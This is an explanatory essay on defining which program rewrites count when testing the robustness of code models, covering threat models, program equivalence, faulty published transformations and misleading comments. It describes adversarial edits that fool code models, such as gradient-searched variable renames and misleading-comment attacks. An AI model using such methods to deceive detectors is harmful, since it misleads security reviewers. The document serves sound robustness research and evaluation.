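# Which program edits should count when testing the robustness of code models

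## What it means to call a code model robust

A code model is a machine-learning model that takes source code as input. Some are small networks built for one task, such as code2vec, which predicts a Java method's name from its body. Others, such as CodeBERT, learn from large collections of public code before engineers adapt them to a task. General-purpose language models handle code among many other tasks. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies, divides the field in roughly this way. Coding agents are a further kind, in which software lets a language model open files, run commands and edit a project over many steps.

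A code model is robust if its answers stay correct when someone rewrites a program in ways that should not matter. For example, a model that finds a security hole in a function should still find it after someone renames a variable. Few people would dispute that renaming should count, but there is disagreement about which other rewrites should. A model's measured robustness depends heavily on which ones are included.

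Some vocabulary helps. A transformation is a rule that rewrites programs, such as "rename a local variable". One application of the rule is an edit, and the program that results from one or more edits is a variant of the original. An identifier is a name that the programmer chose, for a variable, function, field or class. The original here will be a short Python function that sums item prices and adds tax:

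```python
def total_price(items, tax):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total += item.price
    return total + tax
```

What counts as a correct answer depends on the task. In vulnerability detection, the model classifies code as containing a security flaw or not. In code summarisation, it describes or names the code, so "adds up item prices and tax" would be correct for this function. In clone detection, it judges whether two programs do the same job, such as this function and one built on Python's `sum`. In output prediction, it is given code and an input and predicts the result. For two items priced 3 and 4, with a tax of 1, the correct answer is 8. In program repair, it corrects faulty code, such as a version of this function that omits the tax. Issue-fixing agents get a whole repository and a written bug report. Their usual benchmark, SWE-bench, has 2,294 real GitHub issues,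 with tests that check whether a fix works. SWE-bench Verified is a hand-checked subset of 500.

Testers usually check robustness with metamorphic testing. They apply a transformation that preserves the program's behaviour, such as replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop (an example from Asgari and colleagues). They then run the model on the original and the variant, and count a changed answer as a failure. This way, they don't have to work out the right answer for each new program.

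Code models that score well on original programs often score much lower after edits that preserve the programs' behaviour. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026), such edits reduced a CodeBERT clone detector's F1, a score that combines missed and false matches, from 94.06% to 19.89%. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched Gemini-3-Pro at predicting the output of the original programs but did about 23 points worse after either renaming or syntax changes, while Gemini-3-Pro's performance fell less. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, rewrote the repositories behind SWE-bench Verified and reworded the issues, and agents' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. The same changes did not lower success on issues newer than the models, so familiarity with well-known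 repositories probably explains much of the drop.

These figures come from different sets of edits, so readers can't compare them without knowing what each set contains. Such comparisons were easier in research on images.

### The distance that images have

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then gave a simple account of which changes should not matter. Treat the picture as a list of pixel values x and the change as a list η of the same length. The rule is that no pixel may move by as much as a small number ε:

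$$\max_i |\eta_i| < \epsilon$$

They based the rule on how images are stored. A digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller differences, but classifiers do. For a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes only slightly. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time.

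Later work mostly allows larger changes. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, a common limit is 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 models built to withstand changes of that size. The most robust classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks. The problem is far from solved, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues complain in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), but it is clear exactly what the 75.28% measures.

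The limit on distance bounds what an attacker may do and gives a reason to expect the right answer to stay the same. That reason rests on an assumption, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, that a small enough change does not alter the true class of the picture. For example, a picture of a cat with every pixel 3% brighter or darker is still a picture of a cat.

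### Why program text has no such distance

*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) notes that, by contrast, "every change is perceptible in code." A programmer comparing two files can see even a single altered letter. The bigger problem is that the size of a textual change is almost useless for predicting its effect.

In 2003 someone broke into a server that held a copy of the Linux kernel's source and added two lines. The lines contained `current->uid = 0` where a reader would expect a comparison, according to the magazine of USENIX, an association for computing-systems research. In C, `==` compares two values and `=` assigns one. User number 0 is the administrator, so with one `=` missing, code that looked like a check on the user's identity gave that user full control. Princeton CITP's *Linux Backdoor Attempt Thwarted* prints the lines with a challenge to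 spot the problem. A one-character change can also break the pricing function. If the last `+` becomes `-`, every total with a nonzero tax comes out wrong.

Large changes can leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Chen and colleagues renamed classes, functions and files across entire repositories (in their example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`), shuffled the order of definitions and rewrote the code around each bug. They kept a reordered or rewritten repository only if the tests that had passed still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Such a variant is very far from its original by any count of altered characters, but it poses the same task.

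Researchers on code have mostly replaced the requirement that an edit be small with the requirement that it preserve the program's behaviour. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) explain that code has no counterpart to a change that a person cannot see, so they allow semantics-preserving transformations, which leave a program's observable behaviour unchanged on every input. This condition is demanding, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether it holds.

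Robustness tests for code models still use numerical limits. Ramakrishnan and colleagues let their adversary apply k transformations in sequence. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) limits the attacker to r identifiers and aims to prove that the model's prediction stays the same whichever r or fewer are changed. These counts make results comparable and limit how much an attacker may edit, but unlike pixel distance, they give no grounds for assuming that the right answer stays the same. Renaming `total` to `subtotal` counts as one identifier, and so does renaming it to a string of gibberish or to something misleading. Researchers therefore have to argue separately for each edit that it preserves the right answer.

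### Threat models and claims that can fail

Security researchers state such limits in a threat model. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains nothing from the opposite error. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the adversary has the whole model and its parameters, to black-box access, where the adversary can at most send queries and read answers. Capabilities are the changes the adversary can make to the input. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the same three properties and by the stage of learning at which they happen.

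Carlini and colleagues want a threat model even where nobody expects an attack, and their argument is more about science than security. They argue that without one, a robustness claim is often either impossible or trivial to falsify, whereas a scientific claim has to be one that some experiment could contradict. Suppose a developer announces that a vulnerability detector is robust but does not say which edits the claim covers. If a critic renames a variable to a random string and the detector misses the flaw, the developer can reply that nobody writes names like that, so the failure does not count. The developer can dismiss any other edit the same way, so no experiment can contradict the claim. If the claim is instead taken to cover every possible edit, the critic can refute it by padding the file with junk until it no longer fits into the model's input, but nobody learns anything from that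 failure.

The remedy is to write down the perturbation set before testing. This set contains all the variants of a program on which the model should stay correct. Critics must also judge the robustness claim against this set. If the developer claimed robustness only to renaming, a failure on a rewritten loop is worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

For code models, it makes sense to define "threat model" broadly, as the stated assumptions about which edits can occur, who or what chooses them, and with what goal and knowledge. The edits may come from an attacker, a formatting tool, or a colleague with different habits. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) assumes an adversary with black-box access who reworks prompts until the model writes faulty code, and applies the same threat model to users' accidental variations. Using one threat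 model for both is convenient, but only the adversary deliberately searches for the model's weaknesses.

### Three questions inside one decision

A tester has to decide which edits the test allows, how to pick among them, and what has to stay the same.

Researchers allow very different edits, sometimes for practical reasons. Yefet and colleagues only renamed local variables and added dead code, which is code that never runs or whose result is never used, because they could do both safely without analysing the program. Reordering statements would have required an analysis. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a catalogue of 14 transformations for whole repositories and drew three at a time.

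Two testers who agree on the allowed edits can still report different scores, because one may search for the most harmful edit while the other picks edits at random. Yefet and colleagues searched for harmful edits using the model's gradients, which indicate how its output would change if the input changed. Given a sorting method, code2vec predicted the name `sort` with 98.54% probability. After they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted `contains` with 99.97% probability. Mahmud and colleagues picked edits at random, without feedback from the agents, and found that success rates fell by up to 6.7 points. They note that an adversary who chose the variants could only do more damage. Searching for harmful edits tests worst-case robustness, the share of programs on which the model is correct for every variant in the perturbation set. Random draws estimate average-case robustness,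 the model's expected accuracy on variants from a stated probability distribution.

An edit used to test robustness must leave the correct answer to the task unchanged. Such an edit is called label-preserving, and it need not preserve the program's behaviour. Asgari and colleagues cite work on type inference in which the testers changed integer constants, so the program computes something else but its variables keep their types. Tests also differ in what they require of the model's answer. Plain metamorphic testing checks only that the prediction does not change, so a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for models that write code, has a stricter standard, under which a model gets credit only if its code passes the tests for every altered prompt.

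### Six edits to one function

Six edits to the pricing function show where the disagreements lie.

| Edit | What changes |
|---|---|
| Sensible rename | `total` becomes `subtotal` throughout |
| Random rename | `total` becomes `q7x2k9d4` throughout |
| Operand swap | the last line becomes `return tax + total` |
| Unread assignment | a new line before the `return`, `currency = "EUR"`, which nothing reads |
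| False comment | a new line before the `return`, `# returns the sum without tax` |
| While loop | an index and a `while` loop replace the `for` loop |

The while-loop variant in full:

```python
def total_price(items, tax):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(items):
        total += items[i].price
        i += 1
    return total + tax
```

Published studies already use edits like these. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes edits very similar to five of them, such as random names that are half letters and half digits. *CodeCrash* (2025), a study of misleading text inside programs, uses false comments.

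Researchers disagree about several of the six even when they use the same words. Wang and colleagues say they admit only edits that occur naturally in practice, and they include random names as "also plausible". *NatGVD* (2025), an attack on vulnerability detectors, counts code as natural if an average developer had a reasonable chance of writing it, and it advises against odd variable names and dead code. By that standard, the random rename and the unread assignment both look doubtful. Mahmud and colleagues deliberately add dead code as a stress test, alongside ordinary tidying. Human annotators disagree too. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024), they judged 58.8% of semantics-preserving edits to buggy programs natural and 19.3% unnatural, and they split over the other 21.9%.

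The false comment doesn't change what the function returns, because Python ignores comments. In one *CodeCrash* example, GPT-4o traced a function step by step to the right output but then gave the answer that the false comments implied. That is an error when the task is to predict the output. It is less clear that a model should disregard a comment when summarising code, because comments are usually good evidence of what the programmer meant.

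Even the edits that look safest in the table, the operand swap and the while loop, are safe only for some kinds of `tax` and `items` values, and the five lines of code do not specify which kinds a caller may pass.

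## When two programs behave the same

The while-loop version of the pricing function works when `items` is a list. If a caller passes a generator, a Python object that produces its items one at a time, the original returns a total but the while-loop version raises an error, because a generator has no length. So whether the two versions behave the same depends on which inputs count, and also on what counts as behaviour.

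### What an observer can see

Mahmud and colleagues give an exact definition for whole repositories. Two repositories are observationally equivalent if, on every possible input:

- both return the same value or raise the same exception;
- both have the same externally observable effects, such as writing to a file;
- whenever one halts, so does the other.

The condition on halting covers programs that run forever. Given an endless generator, the original pricing function never finishes, but the while-loop variant immediately stops with an error. Equivalence is also transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Testers who apply several edits in a row rely on this to justify each edit separately.

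"Every possible input" is a strict condition for a function on its own, since the tester can't see what code calls it. The condition can be easier to meet in a complete program. If every call to `total_price` in the program passes a list, the while loop changes nothing that a user could notice.

The definition ignores running time and memory because almost any rewrite changes them slightly, but for some code timing matters. Python's `hmac.compare_digest(a, b)` and the plain comparison `a == b` give the same answer for any two byte strings. Programmers use the slower function to check secret tokens because `==` can finish sooner when the strings differ early, and an attacker who measures the delay may be able to work out the token. A vulnerability detector would be wrong to treat the two as interchangeable.

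Whether a difference in error messages counts as a difference in behaviour is a matter of judgement. If a caller passes the tax as text, `total + tax` and `tax + total` both raise a `TypeError`, but with different messages. The difference is harmless unless another part of the program reads the message.

Changes to printed output are harder to excuse, since anyone running the program can see them. Yet Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, count five publications that use "add a print statement" as a semantics-preserving transformation. One of them is by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, even though they require a variant to behave the same as the original. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) uses only edits that leave printed output and exceptions unchanged.

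### Why no checker works for every pair

No tool can decide, for every program and its variant, whether the two are equivalent. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Behaving like a given program is one such property.

For equivalence, the argument is short. Take any program `a` that has no visible effects and raises no errors, pick an input `i`, and compare two functions:

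```python
def square(n):
    return n * n

def square_later(n):
    a(i)
    return n * n
```

The two functions are equivalent exactly when `a(i)` finishes, because `square_later` never returns anything if `a(i)` runs forever. A general equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any program halts on any input, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

Rice's theorem still allows proofs that particular pairs of programs are equivalent. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five language models to write such proofs for 200 pairs of equivalent programs, in two small languages designed for the study. Software that checked the steps accepted 56.4% of the proofs at first and 80% once the models could revise them using its feedback. The two strongest models exceeded 97%. Some accepted proofs left claims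 for a solver to verify, so the models had not always derived the whole argument themselves.

The models' informal explanations were less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged that a loop for drawing the Mandelbrot fractal was equivalent to an optimised version of it, but wrongly claimed that certain variables always match at the start of each pass through the outer loop. When the researchers worked through a run by hand, one of those variables was 0 in the first program and 5 in the second. A model's assurance that an edit is safe is therefore weak evidence, even when the edit is safe.

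In practice, researchers rely on rewrite rules they believe are safe, on tests, or on both. A rule comes with an argument that covers every input. For example, renaming a local variable can't change a program's behavior if nothing in the program can read the variable's name. The argument fails if the rule's author overlooked a condition or made a mistake in the code that applies the rule. Tests run the actual variant, so they can catch these mistakes, but only on the inputs tried.

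*Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* uses 51 rule-based transformations that check the names, types, dependencies and control flow around each rewrite, and it discards results that no longer parse. Parsing is a weak safeguard, since changing `total + tax` to `total - tax` alters the program's behavior but still parses. The paper acknowledges that incorrect rewrites could still distort its results. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) compares pairs of model-written programs by generating test inputs from both programs and running each program on all of the inputs.

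### Hidden dependencies in Python

Yefet and colleagues worked on Java and C#, and treated renaming and dead code as safe without analysis. A running Java method has no ordinary way to look up its local variables by name, but a Python function can do this easily. Mahmud and colleagues describe several ways that harmless-looking edits to Python repositories can go wrong.

Swapping the operands of an addition can change what a program does. `a + b` equals `b + a` for numbers, but order matters for strings and lists, and a class can define `+` in any way. Suppose the prices in the pricing function are `Money` objects, and adding two of them keeps the currency of the one on the left. Then `total + tax` might come out in dollars and `tax + total` in euros. Mahmud and colleagues swap operands only where a type-inference tool can establish that both have safe types. Nothing in `total_price` fixes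 the type of `tax`, so their rule would not change the last line.

A rewrite can also change a program's behavior if the module redefines, or shadows, Python's built-in functions. Mahmud and colleagues rewrite `for` loops with the built-ins `iter` and `next`, which also work on generators. But if the module has its own function called `next`, perhaps for moving to the next page of search results, the rewritten loop calls the wrong one. Their rule therefore skips any loop where these names have another meaning. The rule also adds parentheses around tuples written without them, because `for x in a, b` loops over two values, while `iter(a, b)` calls `a` repeatedly until it returns `b`.

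The strangest cases come from reflection, which is code inspecting itself. This function builds its message from the names of its own variables:

```python
def receipt(amount):
    total = round(amount, 2)
    return "Total: {total}".format(**locals())
```

`locals()` collects the function's variables by name, and `format` looks for one called `total`. If a renaming tool changes the variable to `subtotal` but doesn't change the quoted text, the function crashes. An unused assignment can also show up in the result if a function returns `locals()` to its caller. Mahmud and colleagues do not insert such assignments into functions that inspect their own variables.

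Adding an empty method to a class can change what a program does. Some Python classes stand in for another object and pass on any call they don't recognise. Suppose a tester adds an empty method called `save` to such a class. Calls to `save` used to reach the real object and store the data. Now they reach the empty method, which returns nothing, and the data is lost. Mahmud and colleagues skip classes that handle unknown names themselves, as well as several kinds of framework class that restrict what a class may contain.

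Such cases are rare, but a single variant of a repository can involve thousands of rewrites, so a rule that is unsafe only in rare cases will probably encounter one. Mahmud and colleagues therefore skip any site where they can't establish safety from the code. This caution also excludes some harmless edits, such as renaming `total` in the pricing function, because their renaming rule skips variables that a function assigns more than once. Most programmers would accept both this renaming and the operand swap, two of the six edits in the table, but this catalogue would make neither.

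### Published rules that broke programs

Hort and colleagues checked whether the transformations other researchers treat as semantics-preserving really preserve a program's behavior. They found 94 such transformations in 28 publications. Nineteen of the publications shared their code, and four of those offered several transformations for C or C++. Hort and colleagues applied 39 transformations from these four to functions from Devign, a collection of 27,318 C and C++ functions for vulnerability detection. They then read up to 20 results for each transformation and found that 23 of the 39 had changed what at least one function did.

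Some of the failures came from details that the original developers had not planned for. C functions can contain assembly, low-level instructions that may refer to the function's variables by name, and one renaming tool had not taken this into account. Another rule moved the definition of a variable into a loop. In simplified form, it turned

```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) load(i);
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) check(i);
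```

into

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) load(i);
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) check(i);
```

The second loop uses a variable that now exists only inside the first. A compiler would reject this variant, but a tester who only feeds the text to a model would not notice the error.

One bad function was enough to disqualify a transformation, so the figure of 23 out of 39 does not mean that 59% of variants in published studies are wrong. Some of the 23 may also have failed only on Devign and worked on the programs their developers wrote them for. The 16 that passed could still be faulty, since a transformation that breaks 2% of functions has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of passing 20 inspections. Hort and colleagues accept that more extensive checks might expose further faults, and they call for a shared library of transformations with proofs of correctness.

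But bad edits don't explain all the brittleness researchers have measured. When Hort and colleagues ran two vulnerability detectors on variants from the 16 surviving transformations, the predictions changed in 49% of cases.

None of the survivors came from NatGen, a 2022 system that rewrites code to train models. *SCRBench* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about code changes, nevertheless cites NatGen's edits as common practice and borrows its naming scheme and its way of disabling dead code. A precedent in the literature is therefore poor evidence that a transformation is safe. The benchmark's variants may still be correct, since an idea can be sound even if one implementation of it is faulty.

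In other cases the transformation rule itself doesn't preserve behavior. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Improving Syntactic Adversarial Robustness of Pre-trained Models for Code Translation*, reviewed published transformations and marked which ones keep a program's functionality. They rejected "API renaming", which replaces one library function's name with another. In their example, `np.add()` becomes `np.sinc()`, a different mathematical function. Hort and colleagues found the same transformation in three publications that treat it as semantics-preserving.

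Rabin and Alipour (2020), in *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, acknowledge that one of their seven transformations falls short of preserving semantics. It wraps part of a Java method in a try-catch block, which intercepts errors. This changes nothing in normal runs but alters how the program handles errors. If the pricing function were wrapped this way, with a handler that does nothing, an item without a price would no longer cause an error. The function would return no total, and the program would continue. In their tests, the try-catch edit changed 46.88% of the method names that one version of code2vec predicted. Even though the edit alters behavior, those changes may reveal a weakness in the model, because the best name for a method probably doesn't depend on its error handling. Mahmud and colleagues use a similar edit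 that passes on every intercepted error, so it still reaches the caller.

### Checking variants by running them

Mahmud and colleagues also checked their rules with differential testing, running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing the results, before using the rules to evaluate coding agents. *Kaizen* (2026), which applies the method to scientific code translated by language models, credits it to the computer scientist William McKeeman and notes its success in testing compilers.

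The tests came from three Python projects: SymPy for symbolic mathematics (12,994 tests), sqlfluff for checking database queries (10,060) and xarray for labelled arrays of data (19,917). Mahmud and colleagues applied each of the 14 transformations separately, everywhere it fitted, and ran all of the roughly 43,000 tests each time, so they could have traced any failure to its cause. Every test gave the same outcome as it had before the transformation. They also checked every variant they later gave to an agent against the tests for that variant's task.

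This is about as thorough as validation gets in this literature, but Mahmud and colleagues still call it evidence rather than proof. The number of tests is a poor guide to how many of the rewritten lines they reach, and a faulty rewrite could go unnoticed if no test runs it. Three projects also can't contain every unusual construction found in other repositories.

Smaller sets of tests miss more. Yang and colleagues require each variant to pass the original's tests, of which they have five per program. One of their rules replaces `a += b` with `a = a + b`, which they mark as keeping functionality. For numbers, it does. But consider a function that adds fees to a list of prices:

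```python
def add_fees(prices, fees):
    prices += fees
    return prices
```

When a function is passed the list `prices`, `prices += fees` extends the caller's list, while `prices = prices + fees` builds a new list and leaves the caller's unchanged. Both versions return the same value, so tests that check only the return value will pass for both. The difference appears when the caller uses its list again.

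Many benchmarks consist of isolated fragments that nobody can run at all. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, faced this problem with Strike, a tool that searches for edits that fool a model. A language model writes most of Strike's edits, under instructions to preserve behaviour, and software then inspects the results without running them. For dead code, for instance, it checks that the original lines are intact and that the new ones call no functions and assign nothing to existing variables. The results differ by type of edit:

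| Type of edit | Passed | Failed | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier substitution | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |
| Dead code insertion | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Statement reordering | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Control structure replacement | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |

Rewriting loops and conditions is the least certain to preserve behavior. Duan and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the variant passes these checks, but they don't claim that passing proves equivalence.

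For one benchmark, a set of C programs called Juliet, most of the variants could also be compiled and run against the originals. A variant of a vulnerable program had to fail in the same way as the original, and a variant of a safe program had to finish normally with the same output. Between 98.39% and 98.78% of variants met this standard, depending on the model under attack. More than 1% did not, even though the tool had been checking for this kind of mistake.

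### A few bad variants in a worst-case search

If 1 or 2% of variants are invalid, the error is usually tolerable in an average over random edits, because it can move average accuracy by at most two percentage points. The same error rate matters more in a search for the most harmful edit, where a single failure on any variant counts against the model.

Suppose that 2% of candidate edits are invalid, independently of one another, and that a search tries 50 candidates on each program. The probability that it meets at least one invalid candidate is

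$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

A model that predicts the output of every program perfectly can still be marked wrong. When an edit accidentally changes a program's output from 8 to 7, the model answers 7, but the tester expects 8 and records a failure. If every invalid edit changes the output, the model fails on 64% of programs, so its worst-case robustness is 36%, even though its average accuracy on the same candidates is 98%. A model that recognised each original program and repeated the memorised answer would score 100% on both measures.

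This calculation depends on whether invalid candidates occur independently. Faults in a rule tend to cluster because the same unusual construction triggers them. The tester usually doesn't know how the invalid candidates are distributed. They could affect only 2% of the programs, if all of them came from those programs, or every program, if each had one among its 50 candidates.

The more candidates a search tries, the smaller the share of invalid ones must be. A search of 50 candidates has less than a 5% chance of meeting an invalid one only if no more than about one candidate in 1,000 is invalid, again assuming independence. Real searches are often much longer. Strike queried CodeBERT an average of 1,505 times per program on vulnerability detection.

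A tester only has to validate the variants on which the model fails, because only those can lower its worst-case score. The tester can then discard any that are invalid and resume the search. Duan and colleagues did part of this on Juliet. Before they checked behaviour by running the programs, their attack succeeded on 97.83% to 98.82% of the cases they could run. When they counted only variants that kept the original runtime result, the success rate fell to between 96.35% and 97.62%. The correction is small because almost every attack succeeded anyway. If valid edits fooled a model only 3% of the time, a similar number of invalid variants could make up a large part of the recorded failures.

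## When the correct answer stays the same

An edit can preserve behaviour on every input and still spoil a robustness test. Suppose a tester changes names throughout the program that contains the pricing function, consistently and everywhere, so that the function becomes:

```python
def f(players, bonus):
    total = 0
    for player in players:
        total += player.score
    return total + bonus
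```

The renamed function does the same additions as the original. But if the task is to name the function, `total_price` is a good answer for the original and a bad one for the renamed version, where `total_score` fits better. The renaming is therefore semantics-preserving but, for this task, not label-preserving. A tester who counts the new answer as a failure penalises the model for a correct answer.

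An edit can also change what a program does without changing the correct answer. In type inference, a model predicts the type of each variable or expression, such as number or text. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, tested type-inference models for JavaScript and TypeScript and classed most of their edits as either semantics-preserving or label-preserving only. They put renaming variables and object fields in the first group, and changing `2` to `7`, `"get"` to `"load"` or `true` to `false` in the second, since the types stay the same.

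An edit can change a program's output without changing its correct label, and vice versa. Both happen in *COSET*, a benchmark of 84,165 programs (Wang and Christodorescu, 2019). Fourteen PhD students and visiting scholars labelled each program by the strategy it uses, such as bubble sort or merge sort. Replacing a bubble sort with a merge sort changes the label, even though the sorted list is the same. Under their labelling rules, sorting in descending instead of ascending order changes the list but not the label.

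### What each task should be invariant to

A model is invariant to an edit if its answer stays the same. The edits to which it should be invariant differ from task to task:

| Task | Edits that should not change the answer | Edits that can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | Any that give the same output for the given input | Any that give a different output for it |
| Type inference | A different value of the same type | A value of another type |
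| Vulnerability detection | Renaming, or a reworded error message | Adding or removing a safety check |
| Clone detection | Behaviour-preserving edits to either program | A different calculation, under some definitions |
| Algorithm classification | Renaming, or the reverse sort order | Another algorithm with the same result |
| Method naming, summarisation | A `while` loop in place of a `for` loop | Names that suggest another subject |
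| Readability scoring | A different constant | Renaming, or a harder way to write a loop |
| Authorship attribution | A different constant | Another programmer's names and habits |

Output prediction allows some edits that change a program's behaviour, because the question concerns only one input. If a tester adds a line that makes the pricing function return early when the tax is negative, the function behaves differently, but the answer for prices of 3 and 4 and a tax of 1 is still 8.

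In clone detection, whether an edit changes the correct answer depends on what counts as a clone. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) describes the four customary types. Type-1 clones differ only in layout and comments. Type-2 clones may also differ in names, types and literal values, and type-3 clones in a few statements. Type-4 clones do the same job with different code. If the pricing function started from `total = 5`, every total would be 5 too high, yet the two versions would be type-2 clones. Calling them clones is correct for a tool that looks for copied code but wrong for one that looks for interchangeable functions.

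In program repair, the text of the correct answer has to change along with the program. If an edit renames `total` to `subtotal`, a patch that still refers to `total` will crash, so testers need to judge the patch by running it. They also need to check that their edit has not already removed the bug.

Renaming causes the most trouble in readability and authorship tasks, where it can change the correct answer. A model that gave the pricing function the same readability score after `total` became `q7x2k9d4` would be a poor judge of readability. Naming habits are part of the evidence for who wrote a program, so a variant with someone else's names in effect has two authors. The original author is still the correct answer if the claim being tested is that the model can identify programmers who disguise their style.

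### Two channels in one text

These differences between tasks arise because source code combines two channels, as *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes. One channel specifies what the computer does. The other, made up mainly of names and comments, explains the code to people. Computers ignore the second channel, but programmers read both. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017), which Barr and his co-author Devanbu helped write, had already distinguished an algorithmic channel from an explanatory one. Later work such as *NatGen* (2022) calls the two channels formal and natural.

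Casalnuovo and colleagues argue that people use the natural channel to save effort. A programmer who sees a function called `quicksort` will usually trust the name, because stepping through the algorithm is slow. They express this using p(m | ℓ), the probability that a program with text ℓ has meaning m. For the machine, one meaning has probability 1 and all the others 0. For a human reader, the probability is spread over possible meanings, and good names concentrate it on the one the author intended. Familiar code does the same, so an edit can make a program harder to read without changing any names. For example, `i + 1` and `1 + i` are the same sum to a computer, but programmers expect the first.

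In output prediction, the correct answer depends only on the formal channel (the code that determines how the program runs), at least when the model has the whole program. In readability scoring and method naming, it also depends on the natural channel, which includes variable names and comments. An edit confined to the natural channel therefore leaves the correct answer unchanged for output prediction but may change it for the other two tasks.

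### Whether a false comment should count

A misleading name and the false comment from the six edits, `# returns the sum without tax`, change only the natural channel. Researchers disagree about whether a model should ignore them.

The argument for ignoring variable names is that they don't affect how a program runs. Wang and Christodorescu describe a program that prints a chessboard. Most programs in their dataset use `row` for the outer loop and `col` for the inner one. This program did the opposite, and all three classifiers that read source text got it wrong. They conclude that names "should not be considered for any semantics-based classification task".

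The opposing argument is that names and comments are usually true, so a competent reader is right to use them. Names are often the only clue to what code does, for example when a short snippet calls functions defined in another file. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) make this point in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* and hold that neither people nor models should be expected to ignore names. A mismatch between names or comments and what the code does is also informative. Casalnuovo and colleagues consider it a strong sign of confusing or defective code, and they cite AsDroid, a tool that detected malicious Android apps by comparing on-screen text with what the app did.

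If a comment describes the pricing function as returning the sum without tax, either the comment is out of date or `+ tax` is a bug. The function alone doesn't show which, so a repair model that deletes `+ tax` may be doing exactly what the programmer wanted.

Much of this disagreement goes away if testers first ask whether the code alone determines the correct answer. The code alone determines what a complete program outputs on a given input, so adding a false comment preserves the label. The best summary or the right fix also depends on what the programmer intended. A false comment changes the evidence of that intent, so the original answer may no longer be correct.

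Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, would exclude misleading names from attacks on code models by requiring adversarial edits to preserve behaviour and use reasonable names. They object, for instance, to renaming a method from `copy` to `create` when it still calls a copying function. This rule keeps the correct answer the same, but it also rules out the stale comments and poor names that real projects contain.

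### Experiments with misleading text

*CodeCrash* tests output prediction, so the code does determine the answer. It has 1,279 questions, 800 about short synthetic Python functions and 479 about people's solutions to LeetCode problems. One version adds comments that contradict the code, attached to parts such as loops, conditions and return statements. GPT-4o wrote these comments, which were then filtered by hand. A second version puts such messages in `print` statements. This changes what the program prints but not what it returns, so this is another edit that changes behaviour while preserving the answer. A third version adds a comment with a plausible but wrong hint about the output.

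When 17 models had to answer immediately, the false comments reduced their accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points, the false print statements by 13.3 and the wrong hints by 11.1. Neutral placeholder names reduced accuracy less, by 8.2 points on the LeetCode solutions and 2.4 on the synthetic functions, which were all called `f` to begin with.

Telling the models to ignore comments barely helped unless they also reasoned step by step. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3 on the LeetCode questions:

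| | No comments | False comments | False comments, told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 67.8% | 39.7% | 41.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 92.1% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

Models trained to reason at length were less affected by the false comments, but the hints still misled some of them. On the LeetCode questions, hints lowered o3-mini's score by 28.4 points at its high-effort setting and DeepSeek-R1's by only 0.6. All these models are at least a year and a half old, so the exact figures don't reliably predict how current models would score.

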